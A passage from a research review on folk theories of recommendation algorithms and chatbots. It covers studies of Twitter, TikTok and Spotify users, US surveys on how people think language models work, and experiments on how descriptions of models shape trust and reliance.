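People can form a theory of a system before anyone has used it. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would stop showing tweets in chronological order and let an algorithm rank them. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (*Algorithms ruin everything*, 2017) collected 102,827 of their tweets, classified 10,050 by hand and trained software to classify the rest. Of the hand-classified tweets, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive.

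Only 23% of those tweets expressed any theory of what the algorithm would do. About 31% of these theories were "operational", meaning they included some basis for the ranking, such as popularity, relevance or Twitter's own interests. The rest were "abstract" predictions only that an algorithm would change or ruin the timeline. In 11.5% of the theories, Twitter would show people whatever suited Twitter, which is close to the deceiver theory of language models.

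People with more specific theories also tended to make more specific complaints. DeVito and colleagues suggest that a detailed theory may help people make objections that a company can act on. But some of their categories for theories and complaints overlap. Someone who tweets that Twitter is turning into Facebook has stated both a theory (the algorithm will work like Facebook's) and a complaint (Twitter is copying Facebook), so the two are bound to occur together. The study shows how theories and complaints occur together in angry tweets, but it doesn't show that better theories lead to better complaints.

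### Why wrong theories survive

A person can look at a feed every day for years without learning that their theory of it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why. Suppose a user sees no posts from an old friend and considers two explanations: the friend has left Facebook (L), or Facebook is filtering out the friend's posts (F). If S stands for the silence in the feed, then

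P(L | S) / P(F | S) = [P(L) / P(F)] × [P(S | L) / P(S | F)]

The left side is how much more likely L is than F after the user has noticed the silence. The first term on the right is how much more likely L seemed beforehand. The second is how much more likely silence is under L than under F. Silence is almost certain under both, so this term is about 1 and the silence barely changes the user's view. A user who started out thinking L was four times as likely as F will still think so after a year of silence.

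Visiting the friend's page is a much better test. New posts there are very unlikely if the friend has left Facebook, but unsurprising if Facebook is hiding them. A few of the participants who knew about Facebook's filter had found missing posts this way. Most users have no reason to look, because the feed doesn't indicate that anything is missing.

Acting on a theory doesn't necessarily expose its faults either. For *They’ve Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users in the winter of 2022–23 about videos they couldn't get rid of. One man believed he was still seeing videos about antibiotics because a friend had once used his phone to search for a health problem. Nine participants scrolled quickly past unwanted videos, on the theory that TikTok measures how long people watch. Another participant blocked words such as "marriage", "bride"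 and "bridesmaids". Videos with those words disappeared, but other wedding videos kept appearing.

Vera and Ghosh call this "algorithmic persistence" and argue that a more sophisticated theory may not help if the system doesn't respond to what users do. They recruited people who had unwanted videos to complain about, so the study doesn't show how often TikTok's controls work, but it does show how hard it is to learn from failure. When wedding videos keep coming after someone has scrolled past a hundred of them, the theory about viewing time may be wrong, the effect may be slow, or some other signal may outweigh it.

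Controls can also seem to work when they don't. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people settings for a social media feed, some of which worked and some of which did nothing useful. The settings had a placebo effect, making people more satisfied with their feed whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, users often held themselves responsible, even if the controls were working at random. Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that someone controls or understands a system.

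Software changes create another difficulty, since a theory that was right last month may now be wrong. DeVito's study describes four levels of theory. At the lowest level, people know only that an algorithm does something, and one participant called it "internet magic". At the second, they attribute a particular effect to it, such as choosing which posts friends see. At the third, they can list factors they think it weighs, and at the highest, they can say how the factors combine, often as a chain of if-then rules.

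Participants at every level mainly noticed visible changes, such as a new button or layout. When DeVito asked specifically about changes to algorithms, nearly half of the changes they listed were to visible features. People at the two higher levels were more likely to recognise when a change was to the algorithm. They also learned of changes from friends and the news more often than the others, so part of their advantage may have come from being better informed rather than from having a more detailed theory.

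### Friend, machine or censor

Whether people think of a system as more like a person or more like a thing can also affect what they do. *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 30 Spotify users in Costa Rica and focus groups with 22 more, who also drew pictures of how they thought the service worked. Two theories were dominant among these users.

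In the first, Spotify is a kind of person who watches users to recommend music. Participants called it a "buddy" and drew it with eyes, legs and a smile. They mostly accepted the surveillance in exchange for good suggestions, though they didn't necessarily think the friendship was sincere. One woman said that Spotify wanted to be friends because it was making money, and that its smile had no feeling behind it. She held something like both the human-like-mind theory and the deceiver theory.

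In the second theory, Spotify is a machine that users can train. One participant described deleting songs to tell streaming services "Not this". Users who held this theory drew boxes and arrows and talked about feedback.

Participants who saw Spotify as a person alternated between giving in to its recommendations and resisting them. One man felt he couldn't finish a week without playing the list of songs Spotify had chosen for him. A college student sometimes ignored recommendations because they came from an algorithm, and valued suggestions from people more because people made them personally. Participants who saw Spotify as a machine thought good recommendations depended on users continuing to give it feedback, by tapping the heart icon or playing certain songs repeatedly. This belief could lead them to blame themselves for bad recommendations, as Vaccaro's participants did.

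Siles and colleagues deliberately recruited heavy users, most of them well educated, and relied on what they said about their habits. Some participants moved between seeing Spotify as a person and seeing it as a system. The choice sometimes had more to do with identity than with evidence. When one participant described Spotify as a social being, an engineering student asked whether she was studying art. But some engineers in the study saw Spotify as a person and some artists saw it as a system, so profession is a poor guide to which theory someone holds.

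Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, interviewed 15 American TikTok users about identity and the For You page, the app's main feed. Their best-known finding is the "identity strainer" theory, the belief that the algorithm holds back content connected with marginalised groups. Some users tried to counteract the suppression. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (2025) extends the theory with the experiences of Black femme creators, who described TikTok as pushing them into stereotyped roles. One creator whose video does badly can't easily tell whether it was suppressed or just unpopular, but many creators comparing similar videos might be able to.

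Theories of feeds also affect whom people hold responsible. One of Vera and Ghosh's participants wanted to block the accounts whose videos he disliked, until his wife, who made videos herself, told him that it wasn't the creators' fault. Data & Society's *Strategic Knowledge* finds that teenagers on TikTok debate what the algorithm rewards, but that their shared guesswork doesn't include criticism of the people who run the platform. A theory can thus correctly move blame from a creator to an algorithm and still leave out the company. None of these studies had people divide blame for a particular harm, so they show whom people think to blame but not how much blame they assign to each.

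### Teaching users and comparing notes

If wrong theories persist because people get little feedback, teaching them how the system works might help. In a 2012 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, people who better understood a music recommender tended to get more satisfying results from it. This is encouraging, but it is only a correlation, and people who experimented more with the recommender may have both learned more and got better music. The setting was also favourable because users could adjust the recommender, listen to what it played next and judge the result by their own taste.

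*Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories* identifies seven folk theories among Spotify users and proposes that academic libraries use them to design lessons. Teachers would then at least know which mistakes to address, but the paper does not test whether the lessons work.

Users can also find faults in a system they don't understand. Shen and colleagues (2021) use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for when ordinary users detect and investigate harmful behaviour by software while using it. They argue that users can find problems that formal audits miss, because some problems appear only in everyday use.

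Twitter's automatic cropping of photos is one example. In 2020, users noticed that when a tall image contained a white face and a Black face, the preview often showed only the white one. People posted test images with the faces in different positions, and others repeated the tests with new pairs. Twitter had checked the software for bias before releasing it and found none. After the complaints, the company analysed it again, found a modest bias in favour of white faces and largely stopped cropping photos automatically.

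To test the cropping software, users needed a suspicion, a way to change one thing at a time, and a public place to compare results, but not a correct theory of how the software worked. Each pair of faces was a better test than years of looking at one's own feed, because swapping the faces' positions ruled out the possibility that the software always kept the top of the picture.

The well-known cases of everyday auditing are mostly ones where the users were right, and nobody has counted how often users publicly accuse an algorithm of something it didn't do. The cases are therefore limited as a measure of vigilance, because they can't show whether groups of users are good at telling harmful software from harmless software or just quick to object.

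### From feeds to agents

When a feed leaves out a post or an agent leaves out an invoice, the screen looks normal, and a person who doesn't know what should be there has no reason to investigate. The Facebook studies suggest that the user of an agent may also explain the gap by something innocent and familiar, such as the supplier never having sent the invoice. Visiting a friend's page or counting the original files gives the user evidence that doesn't come from the system being checked.

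In one respect, users of an agent should find it easier than users of a feed to correct a wrong theory, because the task often supplies a standard for judging the result. A folder should contain a definite set of invoices, whereas nobody outside TikTok can say exactly which video should come next. But users still have to check the result against that standard, and a silent defect is no more likely to prompt them to check than a post missing from a feed.

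Agents can also explain their behavior, in fluent language, as soon as it surprises a user. The people in the feed studies had to invent their own explanations, ask friends or search the internet. An accurate explanation from an agent could spare the user a long period of guesswork, but an inaccurate one may lead the user to stop looking sooner than if they had received none. The feed studies can't show which happens more often, because feeds offered almost no explanations.

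Learning by trial and error also carries different risks with an agent. The student on Instagram could post unpopular photos for weeks without much harm while working out a theory of hashtags. Feeds can do serious harm, and Vera and Ghosh warn that unwanted videos may worsen mental health problems. But a badly ranked post usually still exists, whereas an agent may delete the only copy of a document. If people begin to theorise about a system only after it has surprised them, the first surprise from an agent could be a loss they can't reverse.

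Habits that work on a recommender may fail on an agent. Spotify adjusts its recommendations to what a person plays, so users who think they are training it are roughly right. Someone who corrects an agent may likewise expect the correction to last, but it will carry over to later sessions only if the product has stored it.

Placebo controls are a risk with agents too. A user who types "be careful and don't delete anything" may feel safer, much as Vaccaro's participants felt more satisfied. Such an instruction can affect what the agent does, but it doesn't make deletion impossible the way removing the agent's permission to delete files would. The user could find out which kind of control they have by testing it on a folder of copies they don't need.

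Everyday auditing is harder to apply to agents. Thousands of people could test Twitter's cropping with the same photos, but agents mostly work on private files that differ from user to user. A user who sees an agent lose an invoice can't easily tell whether the fault is common or caused by something odd in the folder, and sharing the files to find out might expose confidential information. Users could instead share a made-up folder with a known number of invoices, including two with the same name, and compare what their agents do with it.

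## Interviews and surveys on what people think chatbots are

Surveys can show roughly how common a folk theory is, which most of the interview studies of feeds could not. The surveys on language models mainly record Americans' beliefs about chatbots and rarely cover agents. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults what type of AI first came to mind (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), while 3% named search engines. Fewer than 0.5% named agents, according to Pew's full table of answers. People answering a survey question about "AI" are therefore more likely to be thinking of a chatbot than of any other product, and very unlikely to be thinking of an agent.

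### Looking up answers or predicting words

The most direct figures on the lookup and word-predictor theories come from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Mishra (2026) analysed the public dataset in *How do people think AI works?*. Respondents were asked what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt and were offered four answers.

| Answer | Share | Closest folk theory |
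|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Lookup |
| Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% | Word predictor |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Lookup |
| A human in the background writes each answer | 6% | None of the four |

The first and third answers are both forms of the lookup theory, so about two-thirds of the public chose a form of it. The 28% figure probably overstates belief in the word-predictor theory as defined here, because respondents could choose that answer without believing that a model only predicts words. No answer mentioned thinking or understanding, so respondents couldn't choose the human-like-mind theory.

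The shares add up to 100%, so the survey apparently had no "don't know" option, and some people may have guessed. If they guessed at random, about a quarter of them would have chosen each answer. Only 6% of the sample chose the human writer, so random guessers could make up at most 24% of it, and even then 39% of the sample would have chosen the database for a reason. But people with no idea how a chatbot works can usually rule out a human typist and guess among the other three answers, and the results don't distinguish them from people with a firm theory.

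Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people how they work. Among regular users, 44% chose the database and 27% chose word prediction, almost the same as among the general public. Facebook users could likewise look at their feeds for years without discovering the filter. A chatbot's answer looks much the same whether the model retrieved it or generated it, so ordinary use gives people little evidence of which it did.

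People were somewhat better informed about training. When asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% said the systems read huge amounts of text. But 33% thought programmers wrote rules for writing, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Both the latter beliefs fit well with the lookup theory, since somebody has to put the answers or the script into the machine. College graduates and frequent users were more likely to choose the correct answer, and older people tended to choose the programmers' rules.

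Mishra plausibly worries that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much, but many of them seem to know it can be wrong. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025, two months after the Searchlight survey, and 74.4% agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong. Two-thirds of the Searchlight respondents chose the lookup theory, so if both surveys describe the same public, at least 40% of adults hold that theory and also accept that an AI's answers might be wrong. In the October survey, only 8.6% agreed that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up, and 67.6% disagreed.

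These people may still expect the wrong kind of error. A database can be out of date or contain a data-entry error, so someone who expects these errors might ask how recent an answer is without wondering whether the model invented it. Eom and colleagues did ask about invented answers, but mostly with statements that respondents could reject without knowing how a model comes to invent them.

People do worse on questions about the word "hallucination", the usual term for a model's invented answers. In the Searchlight survey, 51% knew what it meant, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know that AI can make things up, but the surveys by Eom and colleagues suggest that many people know this without knowing the word. In those surveys, 39.7% of respondents said they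 knew what people mean by an AI hallucinating, while 74.4% knew that a definitive answer might be wrong.

People describe AI quite differently when they aren't given a list of answers. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They collected 11,790 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024, then used software and their own judgement to sort most of them into 20 groups. The largest were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Another 5% described AI as a library or encyclopedia. Together with the search engine group, about 14% of the metaphors clearly expressed the lookup theory, compared with two-thirds of the answers in the Searchlight survey.

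None of the 20 groups corresponds to predicting words, although one participant described a computer "predicting the next word" with no understanding. Perhaps people can recognise this explanation on a list but seldom think of it themselves. Asking for a metaphor also discouraged this answer, because "it predicts words" isn't a metaphor. Many metaphors also contain little information about how a chatbot works. Someone who compares AI to a Swiss Army knife has explained what it is good for, but could hold any of the theories about how it works.

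### How many people see a mind

Estimates of how many people credit language models with minds range from about a tenth to two-thirds, depending on the question. The psychologists Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 Americans about ChatGPT for a 2024 paper described by the University of Waterloo. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 more people the same question about a year later. Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, reports Elon University's January 2025 survey of 500 American users of language models. BroBible covered a survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, which asked 3,500 Americans about AI in general.

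| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | ChatGPT has at least some capacity for consciousness | About 67% |
| Colombatto and colleagues | The same | 57% |
| Rainie | The model they use most acts as if it understands them, at least some of the time | 40% |
| Rainie | It shows a capacity to think and reason, at least some of the time | 39% |
| Sentience Institute | AI is already sentient | About 20% |
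| Rainie | The model they use most seems to express sadness | 11% |

Participants rated ChatGPT from 1 (clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). The highest figures are easy to misread because the researchers counted any rating above 1 as attributing some possibility of consciousness. In the 2025 paper, half of the participants rated ChatGPT 6 or lower. Someone who gives a 3 may only be unwilling to rule out consciousness, as some philosophers are.

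Rainie's questions have a different weakness because they are about how a model "seems" or "acts". A person could truthfully say a model seems sad while believing it feels nothing. The answers describe the impression a chatbot makes, which may influence people even if they reject it on reflection.

Most people also distinguish thinking from feeling. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants to rate ChatGPT on 20 mental capacities, using the same 100-point scale. The average rating was 59 for capacities connected with intelligence, such as planning, reasoning and memory, and 12 for capacities connected with experience, such as fear, pleasure and guilt. Only a minority therefore seems to hold the full human-like-mind theory, that chatbots have understanding, intentions and feelings, though many more people believe that chatbots understand.

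It is unclear whether this theory is spreading. The share of participants who gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness rose from 33% in the first survey to 43% in the second. The two aren't perfectly comparable, because the second study added a task in which participants took advice from ChatGPT. But the task doesn't obviously explain the drop in attributed consciousness, since participants who did it before giving their ratings gave slightly higher ones. The University of Waterloo also reports that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to credit it with consciousness, so the belief might become more common as use grows.

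Over much the same period, Cheng and colleagues found that metaphors for AI became 34% more likely to be human-like. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer. To score each metaphor, the researchers had a language model estimate how naturally different pronouns could take the place of "AI" in the sentence:

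A = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

Here P is the probability the model assigns to the pronouns. "He is a teacher" is much more natural than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" scores above zero and counts as human-like.

This measures how a sentence reads, which can differ from what its writer believes. One participant compared AI to a professor because "it always has the answer". The comparison is with a person, but the reason fits the lookup theory just as well. Human-like metaphors may have become more common partly because companies sold more chatbots as assistants. People could have started calling them assistants without changing their minds about how chatbots work.

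### Suspicion of the model and of the company

In Rainie's survey, 21% of users had felt manipulated by a language model. The margin of error was up to 5.1 points, so the true share could be about 16% to 26%. These users don't necessarily hold the deceiver theory, since a person could feel manipulated by flattery, a sales pitch or a wrong answer without believing that anybody intended it.

Surveys of users may also miss the most suspicious people, because they avoid chatbots. In Pew Research Center's survey, 51% of adults did not use chatbots. Of these, 45% said a major reason was that they didn't trust chatbots to provide accurate information, and 54% cited concern about how their personal information would be used. Neither reason amounts to a belief in deliberate deception, but that belief is presumably more common among non-users than users.

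Suspicion of the companies is easier to find. Fifty-nine percent of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit. Eom and colleagues found that 28.9% agreed that generative AI systems "are designed to operate with the public's best interest", while 41.6% disagreed, and 46.3% disagreed that the systems are transparent about how they produce content. In Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*, a poll of 1,000 people in June 2025, 39% said generative AI has built-in assumptions that stop it being neutral, 35% called it a neutral tool and 26% were unsure.

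A company can be careless, secretive or biased without trying to mislead its users, so these figures set only a loose upper limit on how many people hold the deceiver theory. The metaphors give a much lower number, with 57 of Cheng and colleagues' respondents, or 0.5%, comparing AI to a thief. Most of them seem to have meant that it takes writers' and artists' work or people's jobs. A user who thinks AI steals from artists may still believe everything it says.

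### Holding several theories at once

For *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups about chatbots such as ChatGPT. They found that people built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. These theories then shaped how people used the chatbots. People also form theories of feeds from experience and from others, but they seldom have much technical vocabulary to interpret. Such vocabulary can mislead, since someone who hears that chatbots use "machine learning" might reasonably assume that their chatbot learns from each correction.

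People can easily end up with several theories because they have several sources to draw on. Some of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected combine two or three theories in one sentence. One participant wrote that AI was like "if google pretended to be a human" and gave only the top answers, which combines a lookup theory with a human manner and a suggestion of pretence. Another compared AI to a librarian who can recite every book on the shelves, and a third compared it to a robot that tries to think but has no feelings.

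Interviews show the same mixture. For *Where Information Comes From*, the research centre CNTI recruited people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly, and had them share their screens while they used one. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library", yet many interviewees spoke of what chatbots know, understand or think. Some clearly meant this as shorthand, but others went on to conclude that a chatbot must have read and understood the sources it links to, and would therefore report them accurately. These interviewees trusted chatbots both as stores of information, as in the lookup theory, and as careful readers, as in the human-like-mind theory.

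CNTI corrects its interviewees by stating that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms rather than reasoning. This correction is itself close to the word-predictor theory, and Lin would probably find it too dismissive.

People may also talk about a machine in ways that don't match what they believe about it. *The Embodied Hijack*, a paper on how human minds respond to AI, cites a systematic review of research on artificial agents, which found that users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledge don't have them. These users aren't necessarily confused, because they may be switching between two views of the system without noticing, much as Dennett's chess player could treat the computer as an opponent or as a machine.

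Some combinations of answers are harder to reconcile. Eom and colleagues found that 41.5% of adults agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do, while 65.3% agreed that such a system should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions. These shares add up to 106.8%, so at least 6.8% of respondents agreed with both statements, and the overlap is probably larger. Some of them may have meant that the company should be held responsible for its system. Others may have had a different situation in mind for each statement, perhaps a chatbot writing a poem on request for the first and a machine refusing a loan for the second.

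If many people hold more than one theory, a question that allows only one answer can give unstable results. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 30 hold only the lookup theory, 20 hold only the word-predictor theory and 50 hold both. Depending on which theory the 50 think of first, a survey could report anything from 30% to 80% for the lookup theory. A recent news story about invented references, or the order of the answers on the screen, might change many of their answers. This is a reason to treat the 45% and 28% in the Searchlight survey as the shares who chose each answer on one occasion, not as the sizes of two separate groups.

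### What makes users check an answer

When interviewees in CNTI's study checked a chatbot's answer, they usually did so because the answer contradicted what they already thought or because a mistake would have serious consequences. People looking into legal procedures, for instance, confirmed the answer with a government website or a law firm. One American relied fully on chatbots only for things that didn't matter much.

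Users are sensible to check answers more when the stakes are higher, but if they check only when an answer feels wrong, they miss any mistake that fits their expectations. The interviewees who caught outdated answers did so because they already knew the subject. One noticed that a chatbot had given last year's football schedule, which someone new to football would have had no reason to check.

Links to sources reduced checking. Most interviewees looked at the names of the linked sites, judged whether they were respectable, and assumed that the chatbot's text matched them. An American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". A model can attach a real link to a claim that the page doesn't support, and a user would discover this only by opening the page. Skipping that step seems sensible under the lookup theory, because if the chatbot retrieved its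 answer from a page, the page must contain the answer.

When people did check, the most common method was to ask a second chatbot the same question. This can reveal a mistake that only one of them makes, but developers train competing models on much of the same public text, so both chatbots may repeat the same error. Others asked the chatbot to use only "verified" sources or give "proof-based answers". This may improve the answer, but the chatbot is still checking its own work. A few people followed the links and compared the text. Only this method tests the answer against the source it cites.

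Well over half of the interviewees had received inaccurate information from a chatbot at least once, though few could describe a specific case. They tended to correct the chatbot gently and carry on, but had no such patience with news articles. CNTI attributes this to the interactivity of chatbots, which gives them a second chance. Forgiving mistakes this way usually does little harm in a conversation, but it would be riskier with an agent.

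### Where users think their information goes

A chatbot connected to other services is closer to an agent, and its users have to picture several companies as well as a model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 Americans while they went through the steps of booking a New York hotel with Gemini and with ChatGPT. Gemini, which Google makes, used Google's own hotel service, and ChatGPT used a plugin (an add-on service) from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew where they thought their information had gone.

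Their drawings fell into four types, which differ mainly in the part that the parent company plays:

- The chatbot does most of the work, collecting the information and exchanging it with the parent company to complete the booking.
- The chatbot is only a window, and the parent company arranges the booking through other services.
- The chatbot and the parent company are the same thing.
- The chatbot passes the information straight to the booking service, and the parent company doesn't appear.

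Four people drew each of the first three types when they used Gemini. How they pictured Gemini affected whom they trusted. A man who drew Gemini as the main actor believed Google had strict rules for personal data but didn't have the same confidence in Gemini. He drew a box with a question mark for the unknown places where Gemini might send his details. A woman who saw Gemini as a window on Google worried about giving it her credit card number but felt reassured because she trusted Google.

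The same people understood ChatGPT in simpler and more uniform ways, and on the whole they trusted it more and had fewer concerns. This surprised the researchers, since people usually trust a company's own services more than those of outside partners. One person can therefore have different theories of two products that do the same job. The participants may have had fewer concerns partly because they knew less about who was involved.

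The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers stopped participants before they submitted the booking request, partly to avoid spamming the hotel booking system and partly because both chatbots gave unstable responses. They showed participants a picture of a successful confirmation from Gemini instead. ChatGPT couldn't book hotels directly at the time, even with the plugin. Participants also used invented personal details, so they had nothing to lose if the information was mishandled. Expedia's good reputation may also have helped ChatGPT.

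If a real hotel booking were made for the wrong week, the fault could lie with the model, the company that runs it, the plugin or the hotel. A customer who pictures only a chatbot and a hotel would be unlikely to ask the company or the plugin's developer for an explanation. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues asked about privacy and not about fault. Their participants' drawings do show that some people leave out a company that handles their data.

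### From stated beliefs to behaviour

People can report only the mistakes they have noticed. In Rainie's survey, 23% of users said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on a language model. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 53.3% of adults had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Neither figure measures how often the systems fail or how carefully people check. Suppose one user receives 20 wrong answers and notices two, while another receives five and notices four. The second user is more vigilant and has the more reliable chatbot, but will report more mistakes.

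Cheng and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI and compared the answers with the metaphors they used to describe it. Demographic characteristics and frequency of use explained 12% of the variation in trust. The metaphors, sorted into 20 groups, explained another 3%, and the human-likeness, warmth and competence they implied explained a further 6%. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. These relationships are modest and could run in either direction, since people who already trust AI may choose flattering comparisons.

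Human-likeness also predicted trust less strongly than warmth and competence did. Women and non-binary participants gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. Older people also gave more human-like metaphors than younger people, but they trusted AI more.

Colombatto and colleagues also measured what people did. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what was supposedly ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had taken an earlier version of the quiz, which allowed the researchers to control it. Participants switched 58% of the time when the advice disagreed with their first answer.

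People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't take its advice more often (−0.10). The advice-taking results were about 50 times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was a positive one. Researchers who had asked only about trust would have concluded that people who see ChatGPT as more conscious also rely on it more.

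Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who rated it higher for feelings took it slightly less often. The human-like-mind theory includes both intelligence and feelings, so a survey that asks only whether a chatbot is like a person could group together people who defer to it and people who don't.

Questions about trust had some use, because people who said they trusted ChatGPT on the quiz took more of its advice, with a correlation of 0.58. But taking advice shows reliance rather than vigilance. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as participants were on their own, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones. Participants could also inspect only ChatGPT's choice, so even a very vigilant participant could only compare it with their own knowledge of geography.

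## Experiments that change what people believe about a model

Surveys can show that people who think a chatbot is intelligent take more of its advice, but they can't show that the belief is the cause. Relying on a chatbot might instead make it seem more intelligent. Researchers can test whether the belief affects behavior by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same technology and comparing what the groups do with it. The experiments below used chatbots, a writing assistant and prewritten answers to questions. They concern how people judge text rather than how they supervise work, because none of them involved an agent that takes actions.

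### Three videos about language models

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos of under five minutes each. All three had the same narrator and explained that models learn from huge amounts of text, but one part differed:

- In the machine video, the narrator explained next-word prediction, using the example of a model completing "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." with a likely word such as "beach" or "mountains".
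- In the tool video, the narrator listed uses for a model, such as summarising text, and gave tips on writing requests.
- In the companion video, the narrator compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

The researchers based the videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances, though Dennett would probably have put an explanation of how a program works under the design stance.

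In November 2024, 470 American adults who knew little about AI watched one of the videos or no video. They then rated from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly) how capable language models are of 40 things that minds do. Chen and colleagues divided these capacities into three groups by which ratings tended to rise and fall together.

| Capacities | Example | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
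| Cognitive | Remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | Having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | Feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The companion video raised ratings even when the researchers excluded the five capacities it had touched on from the analysis, so viewers drew some conclusions of their own. But it moved them only a little towards the human-like-mind theory. Although the narrator described a friend who truly cares, viewers still rated models' emotional capacities at only about 2 out of 7.

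The machine video taught the correct half of the word-predictor theory, that a model predicts likely next words. It may not have taught the other half, that a model does nothing more. The narrator said that models "simply predict what word comes next", but viewers credited models with about as much mental capacity as people who had watched nothing did. Viewers may have accepted the explanation and still believed that a machine working this way can reason and remember. The tool video taught functional knowledge and doesn't match any of the four folk theories.

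People who watched the video presenting models as tools reported the most trust in models' output (4.77 out of 7), and those who watched the video presenting them as companions reported the least (4.31). People who watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none, even though the videos portrayed models quite differently.

### Contradictions and wrong answers

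In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants. The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacity to models. This time, participants also answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from an invented model called Theta.

The responses were about 100 words long and gave no sources. The researchers independently varied whether Theta's conclusion was right and whether its explanation contradicted that conclusion. One response correctly concluded that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, but stated halfway through that the government had completely banned diving there. Another wrongly concluded that the platypus is the only mammal that lays eggs, but its explanation was consistent with that conclusion because it denied that echidnas lay eggs.

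The choice of video made almost no difference to overall reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 74% of the time after the tool video and 77% after the companion video, with the other two groups in between. If the videos had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about half the time (p = .487).

Contradictions had a much bigger effect. Participants agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the contradictory ones. Among people who had watched the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the videos about once in 80 experiments (p = .012). The narrator never mentioned that models get facts wrong, so viewers weren't just following a warning.

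But participants could not tell right conclusions from wrong ones. They agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also more confident in their own answers when Theta was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer, and they suspect many participants started with the wrong idea. Responses that were wrong but consistent also contained no sign of the mistake.

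Sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) show the difference between these two abilities more clearly. In the table below, a participant "objects" by choosing the answer that Theta rejected. Both measures are approximate because they come from group averages, and some participants will have objected only because they already believed the other answer.

| What counts as a fault | Participants | Objected to faulty responses | Objected to sound responses | d′ | c |
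|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contradiction | All | 38% | 15% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| A contradiction | Machine video | 43% | 13% | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| A wrong conclusion | All | 20% | 29% | −0.29 | 0.69 |

The machine video seems to have made people better at telling contradictory responses from consistent ones, since d′ rose while c hardly moved. If the video had only made them more suspicious, they would have objected more often to both. For wrong conclusions, d′ was just below zero, meaning participants objected slightly more often to right conclusions than to wrong ones.

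Skill at spotting contradictions did not make participants' answers more accurate on average, because half of the contradictory responses reached the right conclusion. Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly whether or not Theta contradicted itself, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. A contradiction is still worth noticing, since at least one of the two statements must be false. Participants spent about 20 seconds longer on contradictory responses and wrote a follow-up question for Theta 43% of the time, compared with 22% otherwise. Outside the experiment, that extra effort might have led them to a source that settled the question.

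Participants who rated models as having more cognitive capacity agreed with Theta more often, in line with Colombatto and colleagues' findings on ChatGPT. The companion video raised these ratings without measurably raising agreement. The two findings are compatible because an experiment of this size could easily miss the expected effect. Based on Chen and colleagues' estimates, raising someone's ratings by half a point, about as much as the video did, would increase agreement by only about one and a half percentage points.

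Experience with Theta also weakened the companion video's effect. Viewers who answered the questions with Theta before rating models gave them an average of 5.41 for cognitive capacities, compared with 5.83 for viewers who hadn't yet used it. Theta was wrong half the time and contradicted itself half the time, so people had good reason to lower their opinion. The video's effect might last longer with a more reliable model.

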